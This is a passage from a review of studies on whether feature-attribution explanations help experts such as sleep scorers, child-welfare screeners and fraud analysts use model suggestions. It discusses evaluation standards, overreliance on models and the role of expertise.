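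The network marked places where an arousal probably began. For two recordings, the scorers saw these suggestions from the start. For another two, they first scored alone and then used the suggestions to check their work. In each pair, one recording came with plain suggestions and the other with suggestions and explanations. The explanations included the signals that had influenced each suggestion, a chart of the most important signals overall, and the network's confidence.

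Whether the AI helped depends on what counts as correct. The researchers first used a consensus of the scorers' own unaided marks and the clinic's original annotations. After checking their work with the AI, the scorers found 84% of the consensus arousals, up from about two-thirds, but the share of their marks that matched the consensus fell from about half to 44%. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, stayed at 0.57.

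This standard is somewhat biased against the AI, because it would count an arousal that everyone had missed without help as a false alarm. When the researchers used the clinic's annotations alone, the scorers did significantly better with help. But that standard is biased in the AI's favour, because the researchers had trained the network on those annotations, so anyone who follows it will tend to move towards them.

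Kraft and colleagues report that explained suggestions, used as a check, improved performance on individual arousals by a median of about 30% over plain ones. This is a large difference, but performance was measured against the clinic's annotations, and the scorers added more marks when the suggestions came with explanations. They may just have followed the network more. Every scorer also saw the same recording in a given condition, so the recording with explanations may have been easier to check. Even if the explanations helped, the confidence display could have been responsible rather than the feature weights.

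Breathing movements and pulse ranked highest in the chart of important signals, although the profession's guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain-wave recording. The network may have been using breathing and pulse as a shortcut, but the researchers acknowledge that their explanation method could distort the results for some signals. A scorer who noticed the discrepancy therefore couldn't tell whether to doubt the network or the chart.

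Most scorers preferred having help from the start to using it as a check, and this was also faster. They strongly favoured explanations even though these took more time, and seven of the eight were willing to use the system with minor changes or none.

### Expertise and the task

Only the child-welfare study gave experts and non-experts the same task. Before testing the screeners, Zytek and colleagues tested 12 non-experts (data scientists and social scientists), who called the SHAP list helpful in 90.7% of judgements, almost exactly as often as the screeners did. But the non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of judgements, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One non-expert had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred to the model completely.

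So expertise seems to affect how much people rely on a model more than whether they like the list. But data scientists may be unusually willing to trust a model, so other non-experts might have relied on it less. Experience doesn't always prevent heavy reliance. One of the sleep professionals, who was given plain suggestions from the start, checked only the parts of the recording that the network had marked.

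Other results seem to stem more from the task. A fraud analyst already has the details of the transaction and knows what to look for, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts. If so, a list of those signals would add reading time but little information, however expert the reader. The analysts also reviewed mostly borderline transactions, for which the model had no strong evidence either way. A list might be more useful when the model is confident and the expert disagrees.

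In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 crowd workers to compare two whole models and choose which would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. The workers chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP charts and 54.8% with random weights. The SHAP charts may have given these non-experts some help that the fraud analysts didn't get, but both the people and the task were different, so comparing the results can't show which difference mattered.

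Experts may also need practice with the lists. In interviews after the second fraud experiment, one analyst reported reviewing much faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense. Another had carefully checked the explanations against the data and expected to speed up after learning to trust them. Analysts normally get regular feedback on their mistakes, but they got none in the experiment, so they could not learn when a list was worth their attention.
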